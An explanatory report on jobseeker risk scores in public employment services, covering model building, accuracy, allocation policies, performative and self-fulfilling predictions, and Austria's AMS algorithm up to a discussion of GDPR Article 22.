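# Jobseeker risk scores that change the outcomes they predict

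## What does a jobseeker risk score predict, and what is it used to decide?

A jobseeker risk score estimates the probability that a newly unemployed person will still be out of work after a set period, most often twelve months. Government agencies called public employment services register unemployed people, pay or check their benefits, and help them look for work. They use these scores to decide who gets help, how soon and how much. The United States and Australia began doing this in the 1990s, and many European countries have since adopted or tested the scores. When an agency uses a score to decide whether to help someone, that decision can affect whether the person finds a job, so the score can help make its own prediction true or false.

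### Why agencies ration help, and three ways of doing it

Some help for jobseekers costs little, such as having a caseworker, the employee who advises them, look over a CV. Labour market programmes cost far more. They include training, subsidies to employers who hire, sheltered work, directly created jobs and support for starting a business (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, *Trends in PES*, 2026). Germany's employment service spent about 4 billion euros on such programmes in 2021. Part of any such budget goes to people who would have found work anyway, and economists call this spending deadweight. Employment services are also short of staff. The European Commission's *Trends in PES* reports that 62% of European services cut staff between 2023 and 2025, while 63% now use AI to profile jobseekers or match them to vacancies.

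Public employment services have to choose which jobseekers get extra help. *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) compares how member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, make this choice, and finds three methods.

The oldest kind of prediction is a caseworker's judgement. In Germany, a caseworker interviews each new jobseeker for about an hour and judges how hard it will be to find them a job. Until 2017, caseworkers sorted jobseekers into six profiles by expected time out of work, and people in the three profiles with an expected wait of over a year got special support (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*).

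Fixed rules are simpler than risk scores. Until October 2018, the Flemish service aimed to reach jobseekers under 25 within four months and everyone else within twelve. The rule did not track risk very well, since a young Fleming is more likely to find work than a 55-year-old with the same schooling. It reflected the political priority of reducing youth unemployment, and a fixed rule works well for that purpose.

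Statistical profiling, the third method, uses a model fitted to past records to estimate each person's chances. Agencies often mix the methods. The Dutch service calls in people with poor scores early, but it also has a rule to call in everybody else after six months.

In *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers*, Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven (2021) compared three ways of labelling 33.8% of new Flemish jobseekers as high-risk. The statistical model was 66.0% accurate, compared with 58.0% for a rule that picked out people with little education and 50.2% for a lottery. They call the model's gain over a lottery modest, which seems fair.

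Whether models predict better than caseworkers is less clear than the literature tends to suggest. Researchers who say they do mostly cite two studies, one Swiss and one Swedish. In the Swiss trial, caseworkers underestimated how long people would stay unemployed, and their estimates clustered in the middle of the range. The model did the same to a lesser degree and was right in about 60% of cases, but the data stopped at 150 days, so the researchers had to estimate the length of every longer spell. In the Swedish study, the model identified more of the people who went on to long-term unemployment but also raised more false alarms, so it made about as many errors in total as the caseworkers.

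### Building a score

Building a jobseeker risk score starts with data on past cases. *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023) used a 2% sample of German administrative records, which yielded 643,690 unemployment spells among 303,724 people. The spells began between 2010 and 2016.

Bach and colleagues took their outcome and its time limit from German law, under which unemployment becomes long-term after one year; 15.2% of the spells did. Under this definition, time on a training programme does not interrupt a spell, so a person on a long course still counts as unemployed. A spell can also end without the person finding a job, because some people just stop reporting to the agency. Other countries predict different outcomes, as this selection from the comparison by Desiere and colleagues shows.

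| Country or region | What the model predicts | Method | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 3 months of unsubsidised work within 7 months; 6 months of it within 24 | Logistic regression | 80–85% |
| Denmark | Unemployment beyond 26 weeks | Decision tree | Over 60% |
| Flanders | Unemployment beyond 6 months | Random forest | 67% (AUC about 0.76) |
| Ireland | Leaving for a job within 12 months | Probit regression | 70–86% |
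| Netherlands | Unemployment of 12 months | Logistic regression | 70% |
| New Zealand | Lifetime cost of income support, and the change in cost from case management | Random forest; gradient boosting | AUC 0.63–0.83 |
| United States | Using up 26 weeks of unemployment benefit | Logistic regression | None listed |

The modeller then turns each person's history into features, the model's inputs. The German team built 157 features, including age, schooling, previous spells of unemployment, benefits received, the wage and industry of the last job, and past participation in labour market programmes. Every feature had to be known on the day the unemployment spell began, because that is when the agency would compute the score.

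Fitting the model means finding the link between features and outcome in the old cases. Logistic regression, the commonest choice, gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

R = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)))

Here the x's are the features, the b's are the fitted weights and R is the risk score. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. The British and Flemish authorities found in tests that accuracy depended little on the type of model, and Desiere and colleagues consider the quality of the data more important.

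The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the agency needs a cut-off to turn that number into a decision. It can fix the cut-off in advance, say at a 50% risk, or let the budget determine it. Kentucky scored benefit claimants from 1 to 20 and called in everyone with a 20 for a mandatory programme, then everyone with a 19, and so on down until the money ran out.

### How accurate the scores are

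Overall accuracy is a misleading measure when the outcome is rare. In the German data, a model that labelled nobody high-risk would be right about 85% of the time but would identify none of the people who became long-term unemployed. The AUC is more informative. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who became long-term unemployed had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, obtained AUCs between 0.694 and 0.774 on the German records, similar to those of systems deployed elsewhere.

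Bach and colleagues tested their models on 89,710 unemployment spells from 2016. When the best model flagged the riskiest 10%, it caught 29% of all the spells that became long-term, and 37.2% of the flags were correct. Flagging the riskiest 25% caught 57.7% of the long-term spells, but only 29.6% of the flags were correct. These figures imply that about 128 of every 1,000 new spells became long-term. Flagging 250 of those 1,000 would catch 74 of the 128, but would also flag 176 people who would leave unemployment within the year.

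*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) used similar German records to predict the number of days out of work. Its model explained 15% of the variance. To reach three quarters of the people at high risk, an agency using the model would need as many places as there are people at high risk, plus places for about another quarter of all jobseekers. The paper also found that, at this level of accuracy and when there are no more places than people at high risk, adding places generally reaches more of those people than an equal-sized improvement in the model. That comparison leaves out costs, so an agency would have to supply its own figures.

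Two models can be equally good on average and still disagree about individuals. Bach and colleagues compared the top-10% lists from their random forest and their gradient boosting model, which had almost the same AUC. The people on both lists made up 65.1% of the people on either, so roughly one in five on each list was missing from the other. For those jobseekers, access to a programme would depend on which of the two models the modeller chose.

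Accuracy also differs between groups. Kern and colleagues found the predictions about as good for women as for jobseekers overall, worse for non-Germans, and worst for non-German men. Long-term unemployment was about equally common among Germans and non-Germans in the data, but with a cut-off at the top 10% or 25%, the models flagged non-Germans less often and missed more of those who became long-term unemployed. Leaving out nationality and gender made almost no difference to overall accuracy. In Flanders, by contrast, migrants and older or disabled jobseekers were more often placed in the high-risk group by mistake.

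### Three uses of the same score

The most common policy is to help the jobseekers at highest risk first. Under the American system set up in 1993, states rank benefit claimants by their predicted chance of using up their benefits and refer them to re-employment services, starting with those at highest risk, until the places are full. Attendance is compulsory, so some claimants may not want a high score.

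A second policy gives most help to jobseekers with middling scores and limits help for those at either end. The reasoning is that people with good prospects will find work without help, while programmes may do little for people with very poor prospects. Austria designed its three groups on this principle, and since 2016 American states have been free to serve people with a range of scores instead of only those with the highest.

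An agency can also use the score to sort all jobseekers into service tracks. Australia asks each jobseeker up to 49 questions, uses the answers to assign people to service streams of increasing intensity, and uses the same result to set how much it pays the private firms that run the services. In Ireland, jobseekers over 25 with a low or medium chance of leaving unemployment for work meet a caseworker individually soon after registering, while those with a high chance wait up to six months for a personal plan.

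These policies can have opposite effects on the same person's chances of support. The Austrian model predicted lower short-term job prospects for women than for comparable men. Kern and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this would raise women's chances of intensive support if the agency prioritised people with the weakest prospects, and could lower them if it prioritised people in the middle. In the German data, non-Germans were less likely than Germans to qualify under a policy that targeted high-risk jobseekers, but considerably more likely to qualify under one that targeted the middle half of the scores.

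The score estimates who is likely to stay unemployed. Van Landeghem and colleagues stress that profiling models do not show whether a training course would change that, so the score alone cannot settle which policy is right. Some of the research assumes an answer to the policy question without testing it. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues measure a system by the share of the worst-off people it reaches, and *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) likewise counts a success each time a place goes to someone at risk of long-term unemployment. These measures are defensible if need alone should decide who gets a place, but they count a place the same whether it shortens the person's unemployment by a year or not at all. Desiere and colleagues noted that agencies mostly make these policy choices on budget grounds and often lack tests of what works for whom.

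### An example with 1,000 jobseekers

Suppose 1,000 people register as unemployed, and the agency has 500 places on a programme to help them. For the 500 people in the higher-risk group, the programme lowers the risk of long-term unemployment from 60% to 45%. For the other 500, it lowers the risk from 30% to 25%. These numbers are invented, and later sections reuse them.

Each person has two possible outcomes, one with help and one without, and the agency observes only one of them. A counterfactual risk is the risk under a stated action, such as "if we give no support". The treatment effect is the difference that help makes to the risk. Help cuts the risk by 15 percentage points in the higher-risk group and by 5 points in the lower-risk group, so the expected results depend on who gets the places.

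| Who gets the 500 places | Long-term unemployed, higher-risk group | Long-term unemployed, lower-risk group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 300 (60%) | 150 (30%) | 450 |
| A lottery, half of each group | 262.5 (52.5%) | 137.5 (27.5%) | 400 |
| The higher-risk group | 225 (45%) | 150 (30%) | 375 |
| The lower-risk group | 300 (60%) | 125 (25%) | 425 |

Helping the highest-risk people first works better in this example only because the programme has a larger effect on them. If the risks without help stayed at 60% and 30% but the programme cut them by 2 points and 15 points instead, giving the places to the higher-risk group would leave 440 people in long-term unemployment, and giving them to the lower-risk group would leave 375. A score that estimates risk without help would be the same in both versions of the example.

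If the agency used to hand out places by lottery, a model fitted to those records would, with the original numbers, score the two groups at 52.5% and 27.5%. The scores would be well calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, for as long as the lottery continued. But each score would mix the risk with help and the risk without it in the lottery's proportions, so it would not give any individual's risk in either case.

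Then the agency starts to use the scores. If it gives every place to the higher-risk group, that group's rate of long-term unemployment falls from 52.5% to 45%. This is a self-defeating prediction, meaning that its use makes the predicted outcome less likely. If the agency instead decides that the higher-risk group is a poor investment and gives the places to the other 500, the higher-risk group's rate rises from 52.5% to 60%. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, because its use makes the predicted outcome more likely.

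The table shows both shifts because it lists outcomes that no agency observes. Without those outcomes, the Swedish comparison of caseworkers and model was hard to interpret. Desiere and colleagues report that when a jobseeker rated as high-risk got early help and soon returned to work, nobody could tell whether the rating had been wrong or the help had worked.

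## By what routes can a score change the outcome it predicts?

In the example of 1,000 jobseekers, the score changed outcomes because the agency used it to assign places on a programme. Caseworkers may also give a client more or less of their time after seeing the score, jobseekers who hear about it may search differently, and private contractors may neglect clients who look hard to place. A long spell of unemployment, whatever prolonged it, can also damage a person's chances the next time they register. Randomised trials have tested what caseworkers and jobseekers do with forecasts. The evidence on contractors and lasting damage is about unemployment and employment services in general, and little of it concerns scores.

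### Who gets a programme

Here the agency acts on the score, and the jobseeker gains or loses a programme place as a result. Whether this makes a forecast of long-term unemployment more or less likely to come true depends on who gets the places and how the programme affects them. The table shows this using the invented numbers from the example, in which 60% of the higher-risk group become long-term unemployed without support. It compares each policy with a lottery that gives places to half of each group. The last column assumes a harmful programme that adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk. Each cell gives the higher-risk group's rate of long-term unemployment, first under the lottery and then once the agency uses the score.

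| Who gets the places | Support helps | Support does nothing | Support delays re-employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 52.5% → 45%: self-defeating | 60% → 60%: no change | 62.5% → 65%: self-fulfilling |
| Low scorers | 52.5% → 60%: self-fulfilling | 60% → 60%: no change | 62.5% → 60%: self-defeating |

A forecast of a poor outcome fulfils itself when the agency responds by withholding help that works or by giving support that holds people back. Outcomes for the lower-risk group move the opposite way, so forecasts of good and poor outcomes come true or fail together. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of a forecast that defeats itself and one that fulfils itself. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission, while a forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw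 life-saving treatment.

Support can delay a jobseeker's start in work, an effect economists call lock-in and have measured in Swiss job-search programmes. People on a course have less time to look for work, and some put off taking a job until they have finished.

Lock-in can be temporary, and then a programme's measured effect depends on when the agency counts who is still unemployed. Suppose a jobseeker has a 6% chance of finding work each month. The risk of still being unemployed after a year is 0.94¹², or 48%. If the same person spends the first six months on a course without looking for work, and the course raises the monthly chance afterwards to 10%, the risk after a year is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The course has made a forecast of long-term unemployment more likely to come true. After two years, however, the risk of still being unemployed is 15% with the course and 23% without it. Where time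 on a programme counts as unemployment, as in the German data, a year-long course would make the forecast come true by itself.

### Does the forecast have to start out false?

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for an initially false belief that comes true because it changes how people act. In his example of a bank run, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail.

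A risk score can have this effect without being false. In the example, 60% is the higher-risk group's true risk without help. If the agency gives the group no help because of that figure, the prediction comes true, even though help would have kept 75 of the 500 people out of long-term unemployment. An auditor who compared scores with outcomes would find the model perfectly calibrated, whereas an auditor who examined a bank before a run could have shown that the bank was sound.

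Merton's condition fits the people whom a model flags by mistake and whom the agency then leaves without help. For everyone else, the broader idea of "performativity" is more useful. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the term for any causal influence of a prediction on its target, whether or not the prediction was correct at first.

### Caseworkers' time and expectations

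The Swiss trial that compared caseworkers' estimates with a model's also tested what caseworkers do with a forecast. *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung* (Arni and Schiprowski, 2015) evaluates the Jobchancen-Barometer (job-chances barometer), which the canton of Fribourg tried out between 2012 and 2014. At the first long interview, the caseworker recorded details such as the client's motivation and wage demands, and guessed how many days the client would stay unemployed. For a random half of clients, the screen then showed the model's forecast next to the caseworker's guess, and a dial with the client's relative risk. The randomised experiment began in May 2013 and covered 5,806 spells of unemployment.

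Over the whole trial, showing the forecast made no measurable difference to how soon people found work. About half had a job within a year, and the estimated effect on that share was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

Caseworkers were slow to take up the tool, so Arni and Schiprowski also analysed the 3,276 people who registered from October 2013. On average, 12.5% of this group found a job within three months. Showing caseworkers the forecast raised that chance by 1.9 percentage points, which is significant only at the 10% level. The gain came from optimistic forecasts, those of less than 90 more days of unemployment, which raised the chance by about 6 points when shown. Showing forecasts of more than 180 days had no clear effect, though that estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

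In this later group, a good forecast helped clients find work quickly, as it had predicted, and a bad one did no harm that the trial could detect. The caseworkers had moved their own guesses towards the model's, both upwards and downwards. After a good forecast they also cut the wait for the second meeting by about an eighth, though one might have expected them to leave the easy cases alone. They did not change how often they sanctioned clients or sent them on programmes. Arni and Schiprowski suggest that caseworkers may have wanted credit for quick placements, or may have encouraged or pressed clients with good forecasts harder, but they call both ideas speculative. In a survey, the caseworkers said that the forecasts had hardly influenced their decisions.

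The result is fragile because it appears only in the later part of the trial. The trial's registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026), dates from twelve years after the experiment ended, so it is not evidence that the researchers had planned to split the sample at October. The computer also randomised clients rather than caseworkers, so each caseworker could have clients in both groups. If caseworkers made time for the clients with good forecasts by seeing their other clients less, the comparison overstates the net gain.

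Other studies suggest that attention from a caseworker shortens unemployment. Schiprowski found in Swiss records from 2010 to 2012 that a cancelled meeting lengthened unemployment by about 5%, or twelve days, according to ECONtribute, a research cluster at the universities of Cologne and Bonn. *Active Labor Market Policies*, a summary of research by Hainmueller and colleagues, describes a German pilot that put 490 extra caseworkers into 14 offices and shortened unemployment there. Neither study involved a score, but both make it plausible that a caseworker who gives less attention to a client with a poor score can prolong that client's unemployment. It is less clear how attention helps. Schiprowski, Schmidtke and colleagues (2024) found that meetings alone did not make German jobseekers spend more time searching beyond the day of the meeting, so attention may instead help them search more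 effectively.

### What jobseekers do with a forecast

Jobseekers tend to overrate their chances of finding work. Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa, in *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, found that this bias was larger among the long-term unemployed, who did not lower their expectations as time passed. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2019) reports their estimate that excess optimism explains about 10% of long-term unemployment. Telling jobseekers their real prospects might therefore help them find work, which would make a forecast of long unemployment less accurate.

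Between July 2015 and August 2017, Denmark's employment agency used a decision tree to classify new claimants who filled in a voluntary online survey, about 40% of the total. Those classed as high-risk saw an extra paragraph on the screen, which told them that people like them had found it harder to get a new job. For many people, the classification depended on whether they had passed a certain age, which was 28, 29, 54 or 56 according to their other characteristics. In *Job Search, Overoptimism and Statistical Profiling*, Harmon, Mahlstedt and Rasmussen (2024) measured the effect of the message by comparing people just above and just below these age limits, who were otherwise much alike. Six months later, the older group, who had received the message, were 6.8 percentage points less likely to be on unemployment benefit than the younger group, a relative difference of about 16%.

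The forecast was self-defeating by the agency's own measure, unemployment beyond 26 weeks. But people can leave unemployment benefit without finding a job, and the results by age and sex suggest that some did. The table gives the estimated changes after 26 weeks in percentage points, with an asterisk marking those significant at the 5% level.

| Group | On unemployment benefit | In paid work | On another benefit (largest change) | Neither in work nor on benefit |
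|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in their late twenties | −29.7* | +14.2 | Education benefit: +6.8* | +8.1 |
| Women in their late twenties | −4.6 | −9.4 | Parental benefit: +5.9* | +9.5* |
| Men in their mid-fifties | −1.9 | −5.5 | Sickness benefit: +3.5 | +4.5 |
| Women in their mid-fifties | −8.9* | +5.3 | Sickness benefit: +2.1 | +1.5 |

Harmon and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of job search in which bad news lowers the value people place on looking for work. Someone with no good alternative may respond by searching harder, while someone who could go on parental leave or sickness benefit may stop. Harmon and colleagues conclude that the message encouraged young men and older women and discouraged the other two groups. This is plausible, but none of the four estimates for paid work is statistically significant, and there were only 454 young men. The evidence that people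 left unemployment benefit is stronger. If an agency checked its scores against benefit records, it would count a forecast as wrong when the person had left benefit because they had given up looking for work.

Danish caseworkers also saw the classification, so they might have caused the effect. Most said the classification did not influence them. The Fribourg case is a reason to distrust such answers, but here the records support them. Harmon and colleagues found no change in the number of meetings or in referrals to programmes.

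In a Dutch trial in spring 2021, the employment service told about 20,000 jobseekers that their occupation had poor prospects and suggested others that suited their skills. *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* (Belot, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reports results for those who had no job at all and whose occupation was in lasting decline. Eighteen months later, employment was 5.2% higher in this group than among similar people who got no message, and earnings were 6.4% higher. The forecast was about an occupation rather than a person, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the forecast from that of the suggestions. Using a model of the labour market, Belot and colleagues also estimate that for every three extra jobs among people in the trial, there was one fewer among other jobseekers.

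Some jobseekers are too pessimistic about their prospects. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) reports a French experiment with 52,465 people. The researchers used a model to identify likely pessimists and sent some of them a message urging them to search harder and aim for better pay, with figures on what others did and earned. The message raised search time by 0.9 hours a week and, among those who had been searching little, raised the chance of re-employment by 2.9 percentage points. People's stated beliefs about their chances hardly changed, so the message seems to have worked by giving them something to aim for.

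Encouragement can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Crépon and colleagues cite a trial in which information about wages led jobseekers to hold out for more pay and return to work more slowly. ROA's *Motivating Job Seekers* (2026) summarises a Swedish experiment with more than 200,000 people in which supportive emails reduced job applications and slightly lowered employment. These trials show that messages from an employment service can change how people search and whether they find work, but they don't show that a poor forecast will have the effect the agency wants.

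An Australian trial comes closer to testing the effect of a forecast alone. *Job seekers' beliefs, search behavior, and labor market outcomes* (Briscese, Topa and Zanella, 2025) describes a plan to tell a random half of participants how often people of their sex, age and education found work again. About 2,000 people completed the first survey. *The Jobsearch Mindset study* (Cole, Humeniuk and Airo-Farulla, 2025) presented the design in September 2025 without results.

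Jobseekers may also react to what the agency does because of their score. In Kentucky, for example, some claimants stopped claiming benefits when the agency called them in for a compulsory programme.

### Contractors paid by results

Some governments pay private firms to find work for jobseekers, and pay more for clients in categories considered harder to place. In Australia, a risk score helps set the category. The firm then decides how much to spend on each client, based on the fee and its own view of the person. Concentrating on easy-to-place clients is called creaming, and doing little for hard-to-place clients is called parking.

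An invented example shows why a firm might do both. Suppose it earns £5,000 for each client who gets a job. Spending £200 on an easy client raises the chance of a job by 5 percentage points, which is worth £250 to the firm on average. Spending £2,000 on a harder client raises the chance by 15 points, which is worth £750. The firm makes money on the easy client and loses money on the harder one, although its help raises the harder client's chance of a job by three times as much. The firm would profit from helping the harder client only if the government paid more than £13,333 for that job.

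Britain's Work Programme for the long-term unemployed tried to solve this problem by paying higher rates for jobs found by people in harder-to-help groups, as the Institute for Employment Studies explains in *The Work Programme*. It had nine payment groups, based on the benefit a person had previously received. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, report that evaluations nevertheless suggested creaming and parking were both common. *Support All*, which draws on a study of providers and on published performance data, reaches the same conclusion. It attributes the practices to tight budgets, ambitious targets, payment groups that mixed very different people, and fees that did not reflect those differences.

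Because the British groups were based on benefit type, this is evidence about how contractors behave, not about scores. A score could sort people more finely than benefit type does, which would leave less room for creaming. But if the model mistakenly puts a hard-to-help person in an easy category, the fee may not cover the cost of helping, the firm may park that person, and the favourable forecast then fails. Within each category, the firm makes the self-fulfilling forecast. It gives little help to clients it considers hopeless, and some of them stay unemployed for that reason.

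### Damage that carries over to the next score

Suppose one of these routes has kept someone out of work for an extra year. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) cites research indicating that long unemployment can use up savings and harm physical and mental health. The person's skills may also go out of date, and employers may be wary of a long gap. Researchers have tested employers' reactions by sending them fictitious applications that differ in time out of work, and the results have been mixed.

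People who have been unemployed for a year find jobs at a lower rate than people who have just lost one. Long unemployment may itself reduce their chances, but the people who are easiest to hire also leave first, so those still unemployed after a year had poorer chances on average from the start. Mueller and colleagues used jobseekers' own forecasts to separate the two explanations, and attributed most of the decline to the second. If they are right, a long spell does less lasting harm than the raw figures suggest.

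A long spell of unemployment can raise a person's next risk score even if the spell itself did no harm. Previous unemployment is a common input to these models, including the German ones. In past records, people with long spells tended to have poor chances of finding work, so a fitted model raises the score of anyone with such a history. That includes a person whose last spell was long only because the agency withheld a place or put them on a six-month course that did not help. Fybish and Susnjak call this a feature feedback loop, in which a decision based on the model's output changes one of its inputs. If the agency later refits the model to these records, other people's scores can change as well.

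The worse score's effect on this person depends on the agency's policy. If the agency helps the highest-risk people first, it is now more likely to offer this person a place, which limits the harm. But an agency that gives little help to people with very poor prospects may turn the person away again because of a score that its own earlier decision made worse.

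## What happened where a poor score meant less help?

Austria and Poland each designed a system that would give less help to the jobseekers with the worst prospects. The Austrian employment service never put its system into regular use, while Polish labour offices used theirs from 2014 to 2019. In either system, a poor result could itself keep someone unemployed if it excluded them from a programme that would have helped them find work. Both systems ended after disputes about whether the law allowed them to use people's data as they did. The courts did not have to decide whether either system had kept anyone unemployed for longer.

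### Austria's three groups

The Austrian service, the AMS, began work on its model in 2015. Long-term unemployment was high, money was short, and the AMS believed its programmes were becoming less effective. It hired a research firm, Synthesis Forschung, to build the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (labour market chances assistance system), or AMAS, better known as the AMS algorithm. The AMS announced the plan in October 2018 and started a test phase the next month.

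Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed the model's design from official documents. The model estimated each jobseeker's chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months (the short-term estimate) and at least 180 days in the next 24 months (the long-term estimate). A low number therefore meant a poor outlook. The AMS used the two estimates to sort people into three groups. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, describe the support it planned for each group.

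| Group | Who belongs to it | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term chance of at least 66% | Job-search help and minor subsidies, but no wage subsidies, created jobs or general training |
| Middle | Everyone else | The most counselling, and full access to all programmes |
| Low | Long-term chance below 25% | Optional counselling from an outside organisation, and limited access to programmes |

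There were two exceptions. Anyone who already had a job offer went into the high group, and nobody under 25 could fall into the low group.

Synthesis first described the model as a set of logistic regressions. Eppel and colleagues, drawing on later documents, describe a simpler method in which the AMS divided its past clients into small groups with the same combination of thirteen characteristics, such as age, gender, nationality, education, health, occupation and work history. It used the share of each group that had reached the target as the forecast for new clients with the same combination. The AMS made separate calculations for people with incomplete records, including recent immigrants, and for people at twelve stages of unemployment. With two targets, four populations and twelve stages, the system had 96 models. None of them included motivation, debt, addiction or housing problems,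 which the AMS left to its caseworkers.

The public argument was mostly about gender. Synthesis had published the weights of one regression model, in which being a woman lowered the weighted sum by 0.14. That is a fairly small amount, and its effect on support would depend on which cut-off a person was near. If a man had a 66% short-term chance, an otherwise identical woman would have about 63%, which would move her from the high group to the middle one and give her more help. If a weight of the same size applied to the long-term chance, a man at 27% would stay in the middle group, while an otherwise identical woman would fall below the lower cut-off, to 24%, and lose access to most programmes.

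The model also counted care duties against women but not against men. The head of the AMS defended this by saying that care duties had hardly affected men's job prospects in the data. The AMS argued that all the weights in the model only reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market. That may justify the forecast, but it does not justify giving someone less help because employers discriminate against people like them. The AMS at first pointed to a policy of equal funding for men and women as a safeguard, but Allhutter and colleagues report that the policy had recently ended.

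Synthesis reported that 81–91% of the people the model placed in the low group missed the long-term target, depending on the population. So roughly 9–19% of them worked for six months within two years despite the poor forecast. Synthesis published such figures for only a few of the populations the models covered. The figures measure precision, the share of people placed in a group who turn out to belong there, and don't show how many people the model wrongly excluded from the group. Allhutter and colleagues suspect that the 80–85% accuracy listed for Austria in the OECD comparison may be precision too. The AMS said it had set the cut-offs so that errors would fall in the middle group, where a wrongly sorted person would still get full support.

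### Would help have been wasted on the low group?

The AMS defended the plan with the usual argument for concentrating on people with middling scores. It believed that money spent on the high group would mostly go to people who would have found work without it, and that its programmes would do little for the low group. If both beliefs were right, moving money and caseworkers' time to the middle group would get more people into work on the same budget. The AMS also expected the outside counselling for the low group to cost less than its own programmes.

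The argument is valid, but it needs evidence that programmes do less for people with poor prospects, and the forecasts cannot supply it.

Allhutter and colleagues warned that classing people as hopeless could lead the AMS to withhold resources, which would confirm the forecast. They also pointed to a conflict of interest, because the AMS was defending the system by citing its accuracy, and the forecasts would look less accurate if the AMS succeeded in helping people in the low group. They noted that countries such as Australia, Ireland and Sweden used scores to give high-risk people more support early on, and argued that the most disadvantaged people should have first claim on resources. That argument rests on fairness, so it would still hold if programmes helped these people somewhat less.

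Austria's Ombudsman Board, which investigates complaints about public bodies, made the related objection that if people with poor forecasts did as badly as predicted, the AMS's support had failed to improve their prospects. That doesn't necessarily follow, because they might have done even worse without support. For the same reason, the low group's poor results don't show that programmes don't help its members.

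Eppel and colleagues tested the AMS's assumption on records from 2014 to 2017, before the system existed. They built a close copy of the model and worked out which group each unemployed person would have been in. They had to move the cut-offs to 55% and 30% to get groups of about the right size and make-up. About 28% of people fell into the low group, 59% into the middle and 13% into the high. Then they matched each person who had started a programme with up to four similar people who had not, and compared how many were in unsubsidised work three years later.

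| Programme | Share of eligible unemployed people taking part, 2013–2017 | Gain in employment, middle group | Gain in employment, low group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from outside providers | 3.7% | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 0.6% | +5.7 points | +6.5 points |
| Created jobs in public and non-profit bodies | 0.8% | +4.4 points | +5.6 points |
| Wage subsidies, upper estimate | 1.7% | +18.3 points | +23.9 points |
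| Wage subsidies, lower estimate | 1.7% | +1.0 point | 0.0 points |

The upper estimate for wage subsidies compares subsidised workers with similar unemployed people in general, which assumes that none of the subsidised workers would have got the job without the subsidy. The lower estimate compares them with similar people who found an unsubsidised job in the same month, which assumes that all of them would have. The true effect is probably between the two.

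Eppel and colleagues conclude that programmes are generally no less effective for the low group, and that the planned shift would not have brought the efficiency gains the AMS wanted. The figures for created jobs and course subsidies support this. Outside training is a larger exception than "generally" suggests, because it had more participants than the other three programmes combined and its effect in the low group was only half that in the middle group. By these estimates, moving 100 training places from the low group to the middle group would put about two more people in work three years later, while moving 100 created jobs the same way would put about one fewer in work. Eppel and colleagues point out that training raised employment by a similar proportion in both groups, about 10%, but an agency that wants as many people as possible in work should compare the number of extra people employed.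 *Algorithmic Profiling*, which appears to report the same evaluation, is more cautious and finds "no systematic evidence" that programmes do less for the low group.

The matching used records that cover fifteen years of work history but do not measure motivation. If caseworkers had sent the most motivated people in the low group on programmes, the comparison would overstate what the programmes did for them. The study also left out refugees, many of whom the real model placed in the low group. It compares the effects of a place in each group, but not the costs.

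In the low group, an estimated 27.6% of people who received a course subsidy were in work three years later, compared with 21.1% of similar people who did not. Few people took part in any programme, so cutting off access would have hurt those who lost a place far more than it changed the group's average. The loss might not have shown up as longer unemployment, because the programmes raised employment mainly by keeping people in the labour force. Some of those turned away would have stopped looking for work and left the unemployment register.

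Losing a place in training or a created job would not always have made the forecast more likely to come true. The forecast covered only two years, and both programmes had considerable lock-in effects at first, meaning that participants were slower to move into regular jobs while taking part.

The AMS also tested the counselling it intended for the low group, hoping for results at least as good at lower cost. People could choose to go to an outside organisation that concentrated on stabilising their lives before finding them a job. *Impact Evaluation of a New Counselling and Support Programme for Unemployed* (Böheim, Eppel and Mahringer, 2024) compared regions that offered this option with regions that did not, and found that the offer raised costs and did not improve people's results in the labour market. This weakens the financial case for the plan, at least in the form the AMS tested.

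### When does a score count as a decision?

The AMS planned to make caseworkers use AMAS from 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from 1 January unless the AMS could find a suitable legal basis. The law governing the AMS allows it to process jobseekers' data for its work, but the authority argued that the law would have to mention profiling explicitly because profiling creates new information about a person. It also held that AMAS fell under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law.

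Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is unlawful unless the person explicitly consents, a contract with them requires it, or a law permits it and contains safeguards. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to have a human step in, put their own case and challenge the decision.

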